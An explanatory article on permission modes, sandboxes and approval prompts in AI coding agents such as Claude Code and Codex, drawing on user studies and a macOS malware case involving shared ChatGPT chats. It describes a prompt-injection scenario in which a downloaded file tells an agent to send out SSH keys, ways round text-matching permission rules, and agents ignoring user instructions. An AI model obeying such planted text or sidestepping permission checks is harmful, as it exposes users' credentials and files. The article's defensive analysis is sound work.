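# Permission modes in AI tools that run commands on a user's computer

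## From suggesting a command to running it

A permission mode is a setting in an AI tool that determines which actions the tool takes immediately, which need a person's approval and which it refuses. These settings matter most in coding agents, which are AI tools that run commands and edit files on the user's computer in order to write software. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two of the best known. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey by the programming site Stack Overflow, in which 31% of developers reported using AI agents, and a smaller follow-up in April 2026, in which 59% did.

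An ordinary chatbot can answer a technical question with a command, which the person then copies into a terminal, the window where a computer accepts typed commands, and runs by pressing Enter. A coding agent runs the command itself. The person has a say in whether it runs only where the tool's settings allow it, so it helps to know at what point those settings apply.

### The path of a command

A language model produces only text, so it cannot open or delete a file itself. A separate program, called the harness, acts on that text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in OpenAI's tool. The harness sends the model the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, including a shell, the program that interprets typed commands. The model returns either a final message for the user or a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and supplies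 its inputs. According to the independent writer Simon Willison, the harness then extracts the call from the model's reply, executes it and puts the result into a new prompt.

The harness checks the call against the user's settings before executing it. It can run the command, refuse it, or stop and ask the user. If the command goes ahead, the operating system starts it with the user's privileges, so it can normally read, change and delete whatever the user's account can. The output, including any error messages, goes back to the model as input for the next step. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call. Bolin notes that a single request can lead to hundreds of calls.

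UT Austin's lecture *Coding agent fundamentals* explains that nothing changes on disk until the harness runs a tool. In the lecture's example, a request to fix a bug in a search function leads to six processes, including a text search and two test runs. Each process can start other programs. The harness checks the text of the command it starts, but it has no similar check on what the command does once it is running.

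### One request, four arrangements

Suppose a person whose laptop is nearly full asks an AI tool to "free some disk space". The model first proposes `du -d 1 ~`, which lists how much space each folder in the person's home directory takes up. The Downloads folder is the largest, so the model then proposes `find ~/Downloads -type f -mtime +90 -delete`, which deletes every file in that folder last modified more than 90 days ago. Most of those files are old installers, but they include the only copy of some scanned tax documents, so running the command would be a mistake even though it works as written.

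| Arrangement | Who chooses the command | Who can stop it | When the mistake takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | The model suggests; the person decides what to type | The person, by not typing it | When the person presses Enter |
| Approval of each command | The model | The person, by refusing | As soon as the person says yes |
| Standing rule | The model, within limits that the person set earlier | The harness, if another rule forbids it; the person only by interrupting in time | As soon as the model issues the command |
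| Run now, review later | The model | The person only by interrupting in time | Before the review starts |

When the tool only suggests a command, the person can change it before running it. Leaving off `-delete`, for example, lists the matching files, including the tax documents, without deleting them. Many people skip this check and paste what a chatbot gives them, but the slower process gives them a chance to do it.

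When commands wait for approval, the harness shows a permission prompt, a request to allow or refuse one action before it runs. An example in Anthropic's Claude Code documentation includes a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command, and several answers: yes, yes without asking again for commands of this kind, no, and in some cases a switch to a mode in which a second AI model reviews actions in the user's place. In the mode that asks, the disk-space request would produce one such prompt, because Claude Code treats `du` as read-only and runs it without asking, but asks before running `find` with `-delete`. The user is therefore asked at the right moment, before the files are deleted, but did not write the command and can approve it with less effort than typing it would have taken.

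A standing rule sets in advance whether the tool allows, refuses or asks about a whole class of actions. An allow rule lets matching commands run without a prompt. Users often create one by picking "don't ask again", and for shell commands Claude Code keeps the rule for later sessions in the same project. As a precaution, Claude Code still prompts for `find` commands that use `-delete`, even when a rule allows anything beginning with `find`. To skip that prompt, the user has to write out the complete command as a rule. Suppose a user did this in March for a folder that held only installers, then saved tax documents there in April. In August, the same command deletes those documents without a prompt, because the user approved it five months earlier, when the folder had different contents.

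Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, identify this as a general weakness of rules that match text, because one command can have different effects depending on its arguments and the state of the machine. Their title refers to "YOLO mode", the nickname for letting an agent run everything without permission prompts. In this mode, the user reviews the results afterwards, which is too late for the tax documents because `find` with `-delete` does not move files to a trash folder where the user could recover them. Reviewing afterwards protects files only if the system stages the changes, keeping them separate from the real files until the user accepts them. Even with staging, as Zhong and colleagues point out, the user cannot undo an agent's reading of a password.

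### Where the arrangements fall on a scale of autonomy

Engineers have long ranked machines by how much they do without a person. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the idea to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for operating undersea equipment remotely. For AI agents, it adopts the five-level scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which defines each level by the user's role. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator plans and works alongside the agent and can take over at any time. A consultant gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only when it hits an obstacle, such as a missing password, or when a consequential action needs approval. An observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

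Feng and colleagues treat an agent that must consult the user before each action as having low autonomy, so a tool that asks before every command does not put its user in their approver role, despite the name. Their approver is closer to someone who decides beforehand which actions need approval and hears nothing about the rest. A user who lets the tool run commands and reviews them later is close to the observer role, but a user who can also interrupt the agent or send it new instructions has more control than the scale gives an observer.

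Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the model is. The same model with the same tools can sit at any of the five levels, and a permission mode is one way for a developer or user to choose the level. The scale is a weaker guide to how much damage an agent could do. That depends more on what Feng and colleagues call agency, which is determined by the tools the agent can use. A program that does sums all day unsupervised has high autonomy but almost no agency. When Wu and colleagues piloted a questionnaire with the scale's five roles, participants found the roles hard and slow to interpret, and the researchers replaced them with a plain five-point scale from close supervision to independent work.

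### What execution adds to advice

When a tool runs commands instead of suggesting them, the same bad command can take effect sooner and more can follow it. A person who types commands sees the output of each one before starting the next, but a harness returns the output straight to the model and can start the next command without a pause. If the model has misjudged which folder matters, it can act on that mistake many times before anyone looks.

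A chatbot that recommends a `find` command doesn't access the disk, but a coding agent that runs the command does so from inside the user's account. That account usually also holds credentials, including SSH keys, which log the user in to other computers, and access keys for cloud services. The agent can reach these credentials even though the disk-space task doesn't require them, because the operating system grants privileges to the account regardless of the task.

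Access matters more because of prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a file, a web page or a tool's output redirect the agent. This can happen because the model receives both the user's request and the material the agent reads as text. For example, one of the old downloads might be a text file that tells AI assistants to send the contents of the SSH folder to some address. A tool that only gives advice could at worst make a strange suggestion, which the person would still have to carry out, but a tool that runs commands might send the keys before the person reads anything. In the public reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, such instructions appeared in project files, web pages and posts on the code-hosting site GitHub, and they could make an agent leak secrets or give an attacker lasting access to the machine.

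### Instructions, prompts and sandboxes

People who want to prevent this have three kinds of control, which are easy to confuse. The weakest is an instruction to the model, such as "never delete anything outside the project folder". It changes what the model is likely to propose, but not what the harness will run. Zhong and colleagues describe agents that acknowledged an instruction and then ignored it, and others that lost it when the harness condensed a long conversation to save space. Some of the confusion comes from the tools. Codex, according to Bolin, sends the model a description of the permission settings, including which folders it may write to and when it should ask. The same policy then exists both as text that the model may or may not follow and as a check that applies either way.

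Permission prompts and standing rules belong to that check. The harness applies them before a command runs, whatever reason the model gives for running it. They are limited because they work on the command's wording. UT Austin's companion lecture, *Permissions and sandboxing*, explains that a rule against commands beginning with `rm -rf`, a common way to delete whole folders, does not stop a script that deletes the same folders. Anthropic describes a similar gap in rules that forbid reading a file. These rules cover Claude Code's own reading tool and familiar commands such as `cat`, but they do not stop a short Python program that opens the file itself.

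A sandbox works at a lower level. The operating system limits which files and network addresses a command can reach, regardless of what anyone has approved. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that permission decisions are based on the command's text before it starts, while the operating system restricts the running process, even if it does more than the command's name suggests. If a sandbox allows changes only inside a project folder, the command that would delete the tax documents fails even if the person approved it. The limits have to cover the network as well as files because, as Anthropic explains, an agent under an attacker's control could otherwise send out data such as SSH keys.

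However, a sandbox protects only what lies outside it. If the person had started the agent in the Downloads folder, the sandbox would have allowed the deletion. Defaults can also be permissive. According to the June 2026 version of Anthropic's documentation, sandboxed commands could still read SSH keys unless the user excluded them. When a command fails inside the sandbox, many harnesses ask the user whether to run it again without one, so the protection then depends on a permission prompt. For this reason, OpenAI's *Sandbox* treats the sandbox boundary and the rules for when the agent must stop and ask before crossing it as separate controls.

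### Approving an action and understanding it

The harness runs a command once the person approves it, whether or not the person understands it. Understanding the command means knowing, at the moment of approval, which files, accounts or network addresses it will affect, what it will do to them, and whether that fits the request. A log can record the approval but not whether the person understood the command, so researchers have to establish that in some other way.

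A permission prompt shows a command but not its effects. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `cargo build`, a routine command that builds a program. If the project relies on a component that an attacker has tampered with, the build can read the user's SSH key and change the shell's settings, yet the prompt looks the same as usual. An expert might understand every word of the command and still not know what approving it would do. The same problem arises without an attacker in the tax documents example. The person needs a list of the files to refuse that deletion for the right reason, and the command does not contain one.

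Reviewing the finished code does not reveal everything a command did. Wu and colleagues distinguish reviewing code from approving actions, since a command can delete data or expose a secret without leaving a trace in the code. They also cite earlier research which found that showing users a permission request does not ensure that they understand it. Approving a plan is an even weaker safeguard, because the person agrees to an approach before the model has written most of the commands that will carry it out.

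Adding more prompts may not solve this, because people who answer many of them can stop paying attention, a problem called approval fatigue. Anthropic gives it as a reason to use a sandbox, and Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems of the approver role. Neither statement is a measurement of the effect, and Anthropic is recommending a feature of its own product. Still, the effect is plausible, and it would mean that someone who answers two hundred prompts in a day may understand fewer of them than someone who answers five.

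A high approval rate proves little by itself. People may approve nearly everything because nearly everything is harmless, or because they have stopped reading. To tell which, a researcher has to include an action the person should refuse and check whether they refuse it, or ask the person, before a command runs, what they expect it to change.

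## When the AI only advises and the person runs the command

A chatbot's advice takes effect only when someone acts on it. That step is a safeguard only if people look at what they paste and can recognise a problem in it. Researchers have tested both conditions, though mostly with program code rather than terminal commands.

### An experiment from 2022

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people, mostly students, short programming tasks that each left room for a security mistake. They randomly assigned 33 people to use an AI assistant and 14 to work without one. Everyone could search the web. The assistant ran on Codex, an early OpenAI model, not the company's later coding agent of the same name. It sat in a separate panel, and participants copied what they wanted from it into their own answers, so the experiment is a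 fair test of advice.

The researchers analysed five tasks. On four of them, people with the assistant wrote secure answers less often.

| Task | Secure answers with the assistant | Secure answers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message so that others can verify its sender | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one permitted folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |

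The fifth task, in the programming language C, showed no clear difference. On the database task, 36% of the people with the assistant, compared with 7% of those without it, left their code open to SQL injection, an attack that slips database commands into an ordinary input field.

On every task, people with the assistant also rated their own answers as more secure, on average, than the comparison group rated theirs. Within the assistant group, people whose answers were insecure tended to trust the assistant more. On the file task, their average trust rating was 4.0, compared with 1.5 among those who got it right.

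Some participants did check their work. One received code for signing a message, saw from an error that a line was missing, added it, wrote tests and submitted the answer when the tests passed. The tests checked only whether the code worked, so they didn't reveal that it was insecure.

The percentages deserve little weight today. Each person in the small comparison group counts for seven percentage points, and in an analysis that pooled the tasks and allowed for people's backgrounds, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). The assistant is also many generations out of date.

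### Newer assistants

*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) did not support the finding that an assistant makes code less secure. In the study, 159 developers built the login and link pages of a small website with no AI, the free version of Google's Gemini or the paid version. Working solutions averaged 1.81 with no AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini on a security scale from 0 to 5. The differences were not statistically significant, and if anything they favoured Gemini. More experienced programmers did better. Even with Gemini, working solutions still contained, on average, more than half of the flaws the researchers were looking for.

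Overconfidence has been more persistent. In Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, 44 professional developers each did one task with GitHub Copilot, a widely used coding assistant, and another without it. On the harder task, 20 of 22 people got a working solution with Copilot, compared with 10 of 22 without it. Nobody produced a fully secure solution with or without Copilot, although the researchers had said they would assess security. Only three of the 44 rated the solution they wrote with Copilot as insecure, compared with eight for the one they wrote alone, a difference that may be due to chance. Ryu, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Beware EviLLM*, planted security flaws in a chatbot's code, and 17 of 21 participants, most of them graduate students with security training, did not notice.

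Insecure code usually does harm later, when somebody attacks the finished program, whereas a terminal command takes effect at once. *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (Lit, Crowder and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest experiment to running terminal commands on an AI's advice. The researchers asked 15 people, none of them security professionals, to set up a Windows laptop for working from home with a chatbot's help. The chatbot gave sound advice on the first three tasks. For the last two, the researchers secretly swapped in a model they had trained to give bad advice, such as choosing a password of three or four characters or switching off the screen lock. Eight people followed all of the bad advice and four followed some of it.

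The researchers classed 17 reactions to the bad advice as distrustful and 11 as trusting, counting each person's reaction to each piece of advice separately. Some people followed advice they distrusted. One of them had never configured a firewall and followed the instructions with "little confidence in their correctness". People were more likely to distrust bad advice about something familiar. Five of six distrusted the advice about the screen lock, which most computer users understand, but four of six trusted the advice to run several antivirus programs at once.

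The experiment probably overstates how obedient people are at home. The participants had no internet access, and the task sheets told them to act on the chatbot's advice. The laptop was a virtual machine with none of their own files on it. Even so, the experiment shows that a person can suspect an instruction is wrong and still carry it out because they know of nothing better to do. This weakens the case for treating advice-only use as a safeguard.

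### A command pasted in December 2025

In December 2025, a Mac user short of disk space searched Google for "Clear disk space on macOS". Two links near the top of the results led to conversations with the chatbots ChatGPT and Grok, according to *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust* by Huntress, the security company that investigated the incident. The user opened the first, a real ChatGPT conversation on ChatGPT's own website that an attacker had created and made public. It contained numbered steps and a command for the Mac's Terminal, with assurances that the command "safely removes" files and "does not touch your personal data". The user pasted the command and ran it.

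The command downloaded a script, which asked for the "System Password". Once the user typed it, the script tested it in the background, saved it and used it to take full control of the Mac. The script then installed AMOS, a program that collects passwords from browsers and the Mac's built-in password store and looks for cryptocurrency wallets. If the user stopped AMOS, it started again within a second.

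Huntress found similar results for several other searches about freeing space, but it describes only this one infection and gives no count of victims. It calls the links "highly ranked", while IT Brew's *With shared AI chats malware masquerades as help* (2025) and Engadget's *Hackers tricked ChatGPT, Grok and Google into helping them install malware* describe a paid search result. The security company Kaspersky found a related campaign the same month. Tech Edition's *Kaspersky uncovers macOS malware campaign abusing ChatGPT chat-sharing feature* (2025) reports that paid advertisements led people to a shared ChatGPT conversation that posed as an installation guide.

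The victim could have known that the conversation was somebody else's, because they had not asked ChatGPT anything. The familiar web address showed only which site the page was on. The command also contained a web address encoded as what looked like a random string of letters and digits, and a disk clean-up has no obvious need to hide an address. That clue helps only a person who knows roughly what such commands look like, since to anyone else the rest of the line looks just as strange. The password request did not look like a normal macOS dialog either, but this was weak evidence because harmless Terminal commands also use plain-text password prompts.

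No software checked the pasted command before the download. Huntress points out that Gatekeeper, the part of macOS that checks downloaded applications, does not inspect commands in Terminal. A coding agent's controls would not have helped either, because they apply only to commands the agent issues. If an agent had proposed the same command, its harness could have paused to ask the user for approval, and a sandbox with network limits could have blocked the download. In this respect, a user who runs a command suggested by a chatbot can be less protected than one who lets an agent run it.

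Apple has since added a check at this point, which MacRumors' *Apple Details Terminal Anti-Scam Warning in macOS* (2026) dates to the release of macOS 26.4 in March 2026. According to Apple's *If your Mac blocks a Terminal command paste or script*, macOS blocks the paste and warns of possible malware when someone who does not regularly use Terminal pastes a command from a website, a chat agent, a message or a similar source. The user can still choose "Paste Anyway". A separate alert blocks commands in which macOS detects known malware. Apple advises people not to paste a command unless they are certain what it does and where it came from. The December victim would have named ChatGPT as the source, and that answer would have misled them. Apple gives no figures on how many people stop at the alert.

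### How often people use the chance to check

Advice still has the advantage of a slower pace, because the person can question or change each command before running it and sees its result before running the next. This protects against errors that build up over many steps, but much less against a single bad command, since one pasted line can start a script that does everything else, as happened on the Mac in December.

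People also can't assume that an agent will do the checking they skip. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026) looked at whether coding assistants verified research software before installing it. Even when the project displayed a sign of trustworthiness that the assistants could have checked, they checked it in only 8 of 1,344 trials.

Some people do use the time they have to check what the AI suggests. In the 2022 experiment, 87% of the secure answers involved substantial changes to the assistant's suggestions, though better programmers may edit more. *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026) describes developers who treat suggestions as drafts and look for outside confirmation. Eleven of the developers who used Gemini told Jost and colleagues that they relied on their own experience to judge its output. Another admitted not knowing enough about security to tell whether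 the code was insecure. In the interviews for *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), one developer reported reading through AI-written code before running it, but several said that reviews were looser for internal or experimental work. A quick clean-up of one's own laptop would get the looser kind of review.

How people check a command matters as much as whether they check it. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) reports that when scientists described how they verify AI-written code, 52.8% of the accounts mentioned running it to see whether it worked, 19.4% mentioned reading it and 2.8% mentioned asking the AI to explain it. Running code is a sensible way to test a program that draws a chart, but testing a command that deletes files this way deletes the files.

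Asking the chatbot is the easiest check, but few people seem to try it when security is at stake. Only 1% of the requests in the 2022 experiment mentioned security or safety. Of the 44 developers in the Copilot study, two deliberately raised the subject. One asked for a security review, received several recommendations and finished the task without acting on them. The other asked Copilot to double-check its code, and it corrected a setting that would have accepted any server as genuine. Mousavi and colleagues then added a request for a security review to 38 of the saved conversations. Copilot replaced an outdated or unspecified encryption standard in 13 of 14 cases, but it added a missing check of the server's name in only 42%. In the other task, it missed three kinds of flaw entirely. Asking the chatbot can catch some mistakes, but the code may still be unsafe even if it reports no problems.

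People are more willing to follow up when something prompts them. *Do LLMs Consider Security?* (2025) examined real conversations between developers and ChatGPT and found 69 in which the chatbot raised security without being asked. In 14 of them, the developer asked follow-up questions about it. *The AI tool can't make it any worse* (Yardim, Serafini and colleagues, 2026) found that developers put convenience before security, but that explicit security instructions could change this.

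Outside programming, *The Decision to Verify* (2026) asked people who had just used a chatbot to search for information how they decided whether to check its answers. Thirty-three always checked, 115 did so under certain conditions and 51 did not mention checking. Most people said they relied on intuition and checked when an answer sounded wrong. The instructions in the December case were polite, tidy and plausible, so a user relying on intuition would have had little reason to stop.

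No experiment appears to have measured how often people read, question or change a terminal command from a chatbot before they paste it. The Huntress case cannot show how often this happens, because investigators learned of it through a person who ran the command and had no record of anyone who read the same page and closed it. *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025) offers a method that researchers could adapt. In that study, beginners read AI-written code and wrote down the output they expected before they saw the real one, and they struggled to understand the code. A study of commands could ask people which files a command will change before they run it.

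## What browser warnings and Android permissions showed

Phones and web browsers had prompts for approving risky actions years before coding agents existed, and researchers measured how people responded to them. Much of what people now say about approval fatigue comes from those studies. The studies also show that people can look at a request and not understand it, or approve it even when they do.

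### Android's list of permissions

In 2011, an Android phone listed an app's permissions on the last screen before installation. Each permission let the app use something on the phone, such as the camera or the call log. The user could accept the whole list or cancel the installation. Felt, Ha and colleagues tested this screen in *Android Permissions* (2012) with an online survey of 308 Android users and a laboratory study of 25 others.

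In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. People tend to overstate their caution in surveys, so the researchers also watched people install one. They met participants in a coffee shop and, without mentioning their interest in security, asked them to find a coupon app on their own phones. Four of the 24 participants looked at the permissions. Ten others knew about the permissions list but didn't look at it, and the remaining ten didn't know it existed. Three of those who knew about it said they used to read it but had stopped.

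Understanding was worse. Each of the 302 survey respondents answered three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allowed, and only 8 got all three right. An answer had to include every correct option and no wrong one, and 53% of answers included at least one correct option. The permission screen caused some of the mistakes. The permission to place phone calls appeared under the large heading "Services that cost you money", and 32% of people thought it let an app charge purchases to their credit card, while 35% knew it let the app place calls.

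In the laboratory study, people did little better with an app they already used, explaining 39% of its permissions correctly on average. The researchers also asked participants whether the app could send text messages without their knowledge, and 9 of 25 answered correctly, which was no better than guessing. To rule it out, a participant had to know that sending texts needed a separate permission, one of 134 in Android at the time, and notice that it was missing from the list. Even a participant who had written some Android software answered incorrectly.

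A minority did use the screen as Google intended. Five of the 25 paid attention to permissions at least some of the time and could explain most of them. Five people, not all the same ones, described an app they had turned down because of its permissions. Two of those five did badly at explaining permissions, and one could not explain any, so refusing an app is no better proof of understanding than approving one.

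### Twenty-five million browser warnings

The results for browsers were more encouraging. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) used data that Chrome and Firefox users had agreed to share with the browsers' makers. The data covered 25,405,944 full-page warnings in the spring and summer of 2013. After each warning, the user could leave or click through to the site.

The browsers showed a malware warning for sites that might install harmful software and a phishing warning for sites that might trick people into giving away passwords. They showed an SSL warning when they could not confirm a site's identity from its digital certificate. The table gives the share of warnings that users clicked through.

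| Warning | Chrome | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 23.2% | 7.2% |
| Phishing | 18.0% | 9.1% |
| SSL | 70.2% | 33.0% |

Most people turned back at five of the six warnings. Most clicked through the sixth, Chrome's SSL warning, but not necessarily out of carelessness. Malware and phishing warnings were almost always right, while SSL warnings were often false alarms. A certificate that a site owner forgot to renew could trigger the same kind of warning as an attacker intercepting the connection. Clicking through a false alarm was reasonable, and the data could not distinguish people who did that from people who took a real risk.

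The two browsers also counted differently. Firefox normally remembered a decision to trust a site, while Chrome repeated the warning on every visit. In Akhawe and Felt's example, a person who turns back from one site and visits another nine times despite the warning would have a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Chrome also did not let users click through on some important sites, such as PayPal, and those cases were left out of its rate. This could explain up to 15 of the 37 percentage points between the browsers. The Firefox figure is also less certain, because it comes only from people testing a pre-release version.

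Extra clicks do not seem to have put people off. People passed Chrome's malware and phishing warnings more often than Firefox's, even though Chrome's took two clicks and Firefox's took one. So the difference in clicks may not be why people also passed Chrome's SSL warning, which took one click, more often than Firefox's, which took three.

The SSL data also show signs of fatigue. The most common error in Chrome, a certificate from an issuer the browser did not recognise, accounted for 56% of SSL warnings. People clicked through 81.8% of these, about half of them within 1.7 seconds. Expired certificates accounted for 17.6% of warnings, and people clicked through 57.4% of those, more slowly. Repeated exposure to the more common warning could explain this pattern, but people may also be more surprised by an expired certificate, which often appears on a site that worked the day before.

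Technical knowledge did not reliably protect users. Linux users, whom Akhawe and Felt took to be more technical on average, clicked through 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users. Linux does not protect a person who types a password into a fake site. On Chrome's malware warnings, however, Linux users clicked through less often than Windows users.

### How attention wears off

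Habituation is the weakening of a response to a signal that keeps repeating. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, measured it by scanning the brains of 15 people for half an hour a day, five days in a row. Each day, the participants saw 40 different security warnings four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software, and rated how serious each warning was. Activity in the visual areas of the brain fell as warnings repeated. Participants also looked at fewer points on each warning, with the average dropping from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Attention recovered a little overnight, but not enough to make up for the loss.

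Habituation can start almost at once. *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* (Schneier, 2015) quotes an earlier scanning study in which visual activity dropped sharply by the second time people saw a warning. Anderson, Vance and colleagues found in 2014 that habituation was stronger for security warnings than for pictures of ordinary software. They attribute habituation to how the brain works rather than to laziness.

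A scanner cannot show whether people make worse decisions, so Vance and colleagues also ran a three-week experiment on people's own phones. They asked 102 students to install and rank three apps each weekday from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each download, the store listed the app's permissions. The researchers told the students to reject any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record sound at any time or sell their browsing data. The students had to pass a quiz on these rules before starting.

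At first, the students rejected 87% of the apps they should have rejected. After three weeks, those who always saw the same design rejected 55%. They had seen only about five permission lists a day, and more than a third of the lists contained a forbidden permission. The students knew exactly what to look for, so poor understanding cannot explain the fall. Impatience might explain part of it, because each time they rejected an app, they had to find another before they could finish the day's task.

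### Designs that bring attention back

The other students in that experiment saw permission lists that kept changing in colour, layout or animation. They also began by rejecting 87% of the risky apps, but were still rejecting 76% at the end. The content of the lists was no clearer, so the changing appearance must have caused the difference.

Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, tried a more forceful approach. They paid people online to spend five minutes answering the same dialog box as many times as they could. One line in the box showed how many times the person had answered it. After many repetitions, that line changed to an instruction to choose "No". With a plain box, 14% of people obeyed the instruction the first time it appeared. Between 43% and 73% did so with versions that delayed them before they could choose "Yes", for example by revealing the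 line gradually or making them move the mouse across it. The version that made people retype the line worked best.

Printing the line in yellow on black barely helped, with 15% obeying at once. The same colours had worked surprisingly well in an earlier experiment by the same researchers, in which each person saw only one warning. A design that people notice the first time may therefore have no effect by the fiftieth, and a test that shows each person a single prompt would not reveal this.

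The forceful designs also slowed people down. Retyping took the longest, and people had to do it for harmless requests as well as dangerous ones. People who noticed a problem did not always act on it. In early trials for the single-warning experiment, some people saw that the software came from "Miicr0s0ft" and installed it anyway, often because they expected their antivirus program to protect them.

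### Do people ignore all prompts?

Early laboratory studies of browser warnings support the pessimistic view that people click through whatever stands between them and what they want. In some, 90% or more of participants clicked through. But a laboratory can make people less careful. Akhawe and Felt describe a 2007 experiment with a bank's website in which 53% of all participants clicked through an SSL warning, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did. In another study, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced their decision.

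The other reading is that people ignore prompts that are frequent, vague and usually harmless. This fits the browser data better. The same people, using the same browser, mostly obeyed warnings that were nearly always right and mostly dismissed those that were often wrong. It also fits Android, where about 90% of apps asked for permissions and the wording misled people about what those permissions allowed. One participant in the study by Felt and colleagues stopped worrying about apps that requested her location once she saw how many did.

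People may stop paying attention even to prompts that are clear and infrequent. The students in the app store experiment saw few permission lists, knew which permissions to refuse and often encountered one, yet by the end those with the fixed design were approving nearly half of the risky apps. Removing needless prompts should slow the loss of attention, but the experiment gives little reason to expect that fewer prompts would stop it.

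### Asking at the moment of use

Android originally asked for permissions at installation because its designers feared that if apps interrupted people too often, they would say "OK" to everything. Felt and colleagues found that most people dismissed the installation screen anyway. They also pointed out that the screen lacked context, because a person who has not yet opened an app cannot tell which feature needs the camera.

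Android 6.0, released in 2015, moved requests for more sensitive permissions, such as camera, location and contacts, to the moment when an app needs them. The user can refuse one request and keep using the app, or withdraw a permission in the phone's settings. Routine permissions, such as internet access, no longer require a decision. Felt and colleagues had recommended hiding low-risk permissions, but they had advised against letting people decide on each permission separately until they understood the permissions better, because more choices would not give them more control.

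The 2018 experiment came after this change but did not test it. Vance and colleagues showed the full list of permissions before download, as older apps still did, so their results cannot show whether people decide better at the moment of use. The results do suggest that asking at that moment may have a drawback, because an app that does so often makes several requests in a row the first time a person uses it, and repetition reduces attention.

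### How a shell command differs from an app permission

A coding agent's permission prompt has the same advantage of appearing at the moment of use, when the person can compare the command with what they just asked for. In most other respects, a command is harder to judge than an app permission.

Android's permissions come from a fixed list, so a careful person could in principle learn the important ones, but a coding agent's commands have no such list because the model writes each one as needed. Android also restricts an app to the permissions it has been given, so an app with access only to the camera cannot read text messages. Approving a shell command outside a sandbox sets no such limit. A person can also withdraw an app's permission later, but not their approval of a command that has already run.

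The students in the app store experiment lost attention at about five lists a day. A person working with a coding agent could answer more prompts in an hour than those students saw in a week. An experiment described later, with 1,053 people, examines how attention changes over such a session.

A browser shows a phishing warning because the site is on a list of suspected fakes, but a harness often prompts the user only because no rule covers the command. Its prompt is therefore weak evidence of danger, like the SSL warnings that Chrome users usually dismissed. Refusing a command is also more disruptive than leaving a suspicious website, because it can hold up the work the person asked for.

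Phone users who did not understand permissions could rely on people who did. Six of the 25 participants in the 2011 laboratory study had learned about an app's permissions from user reviews or news articles. Felt and colleagues thought that a few experts might protect everyone else by posting warnings about suspicious apps. That works because thousands of people install the same app, but nobody has reviewed a command that a model has just written for one person's computer.

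## OpenAI Codex: limits on commands and rules for asking

By default, OpenAI's Codex runs shell commands in a sandbox, which limits what most of them can do even if nobody reads them first. It asks the user when a command needs to go beyond those limits.

### Two settings

In Codex, the sandbox mode setting controls what a command can reach, and the approval policy setting controls when the agent must ask for approval. The table lists the values of both settings as OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes them.

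| Setting | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox mode | `read-only` | Codex can read files but needs approval to edit them, run commands or use the network |
| Sandbox mode | `workspace-write` (default) | Commands can also change files in the project folder and temporary folders, without network access |
| Sandbox mode | `danger-full-access` | Commands have no limits beyond those of the user's account |
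| Approval policy | `untrusted` (since withdrawn) | Codex asks before any command that it does not recognise as harmless reading |
| Approval policy | `on-request` (default) | Codex asks when it needs to go beyond the sandbox |
| Approval policy | `never` | Codex does not ask |

The risk depends on both settings. In `read-only` mode, an agent that never asks can only read files, and any attempt to do more fails. Combining `never` with `danger-full-access` produces the YOLO mode described earlier, and OpenAI accepts `--yolo` as a name for it.

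*Codex CLI Permission Hardening*, by the independent blogger Vaughan (2026), reports that OpenAI withdrew `untrusted` in version 0.149.0 on 20 August 2026. Codex now stops with an error if a settings file still contains it. This affects people who wanted to approve each change in advance, because under `untrusted` Codex asked before running a command that could change something, even inside the project. Under `on-request`, it leaves such commands to the sandbox. To get those prompts back, a user has to write standing rules for particular commands, such as one that asks before every `git push`, which sends changes to a shared copy of the project.

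### Three commands under the default settings

Suppose a developer starts Codex in a project folder with the default settings and asks it to fix a bug. The model first runs the project's tests, which the harness starts inside the sandbox without asking the developer. According to OpenAI, any program that the tests start has the same limits. The tests can read the project's files and save their results, but a test that tries to contact a server on the internet fails.

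The fix requires a package, which is ready-made code from an online library, so the model proposes a command to download it. The sandbox has no network access, so Codex asks the user for approval. If the user refuses, the model has to find another solution. If the user agrees, this may also lift the limits on files, because Zhong and colleagues report that Codex is one of the harnesses that offer to rerun a blocked command without the sandbox. This is a particular concern with packages, because installing one can run code its makers wrote. A user who often downloads packages can instead allow network access to named addresses, so that the command stays in the sandbox.

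Zhong and colleagues give a real example of the third case, a write outside the project. They asked Codex to replace one word in a file just above the project folder. Codex asked for approval, but the prompt showed a script that checked whether the file existed, printed an error if it didn't, changed the word and searched for the result. The user had to read the whole script to learn that one word would change. One possible answer was "Yes, and don't ask again for sed -i". Since `sed -i` edits files, that answer would also have allowed later edits to other files.

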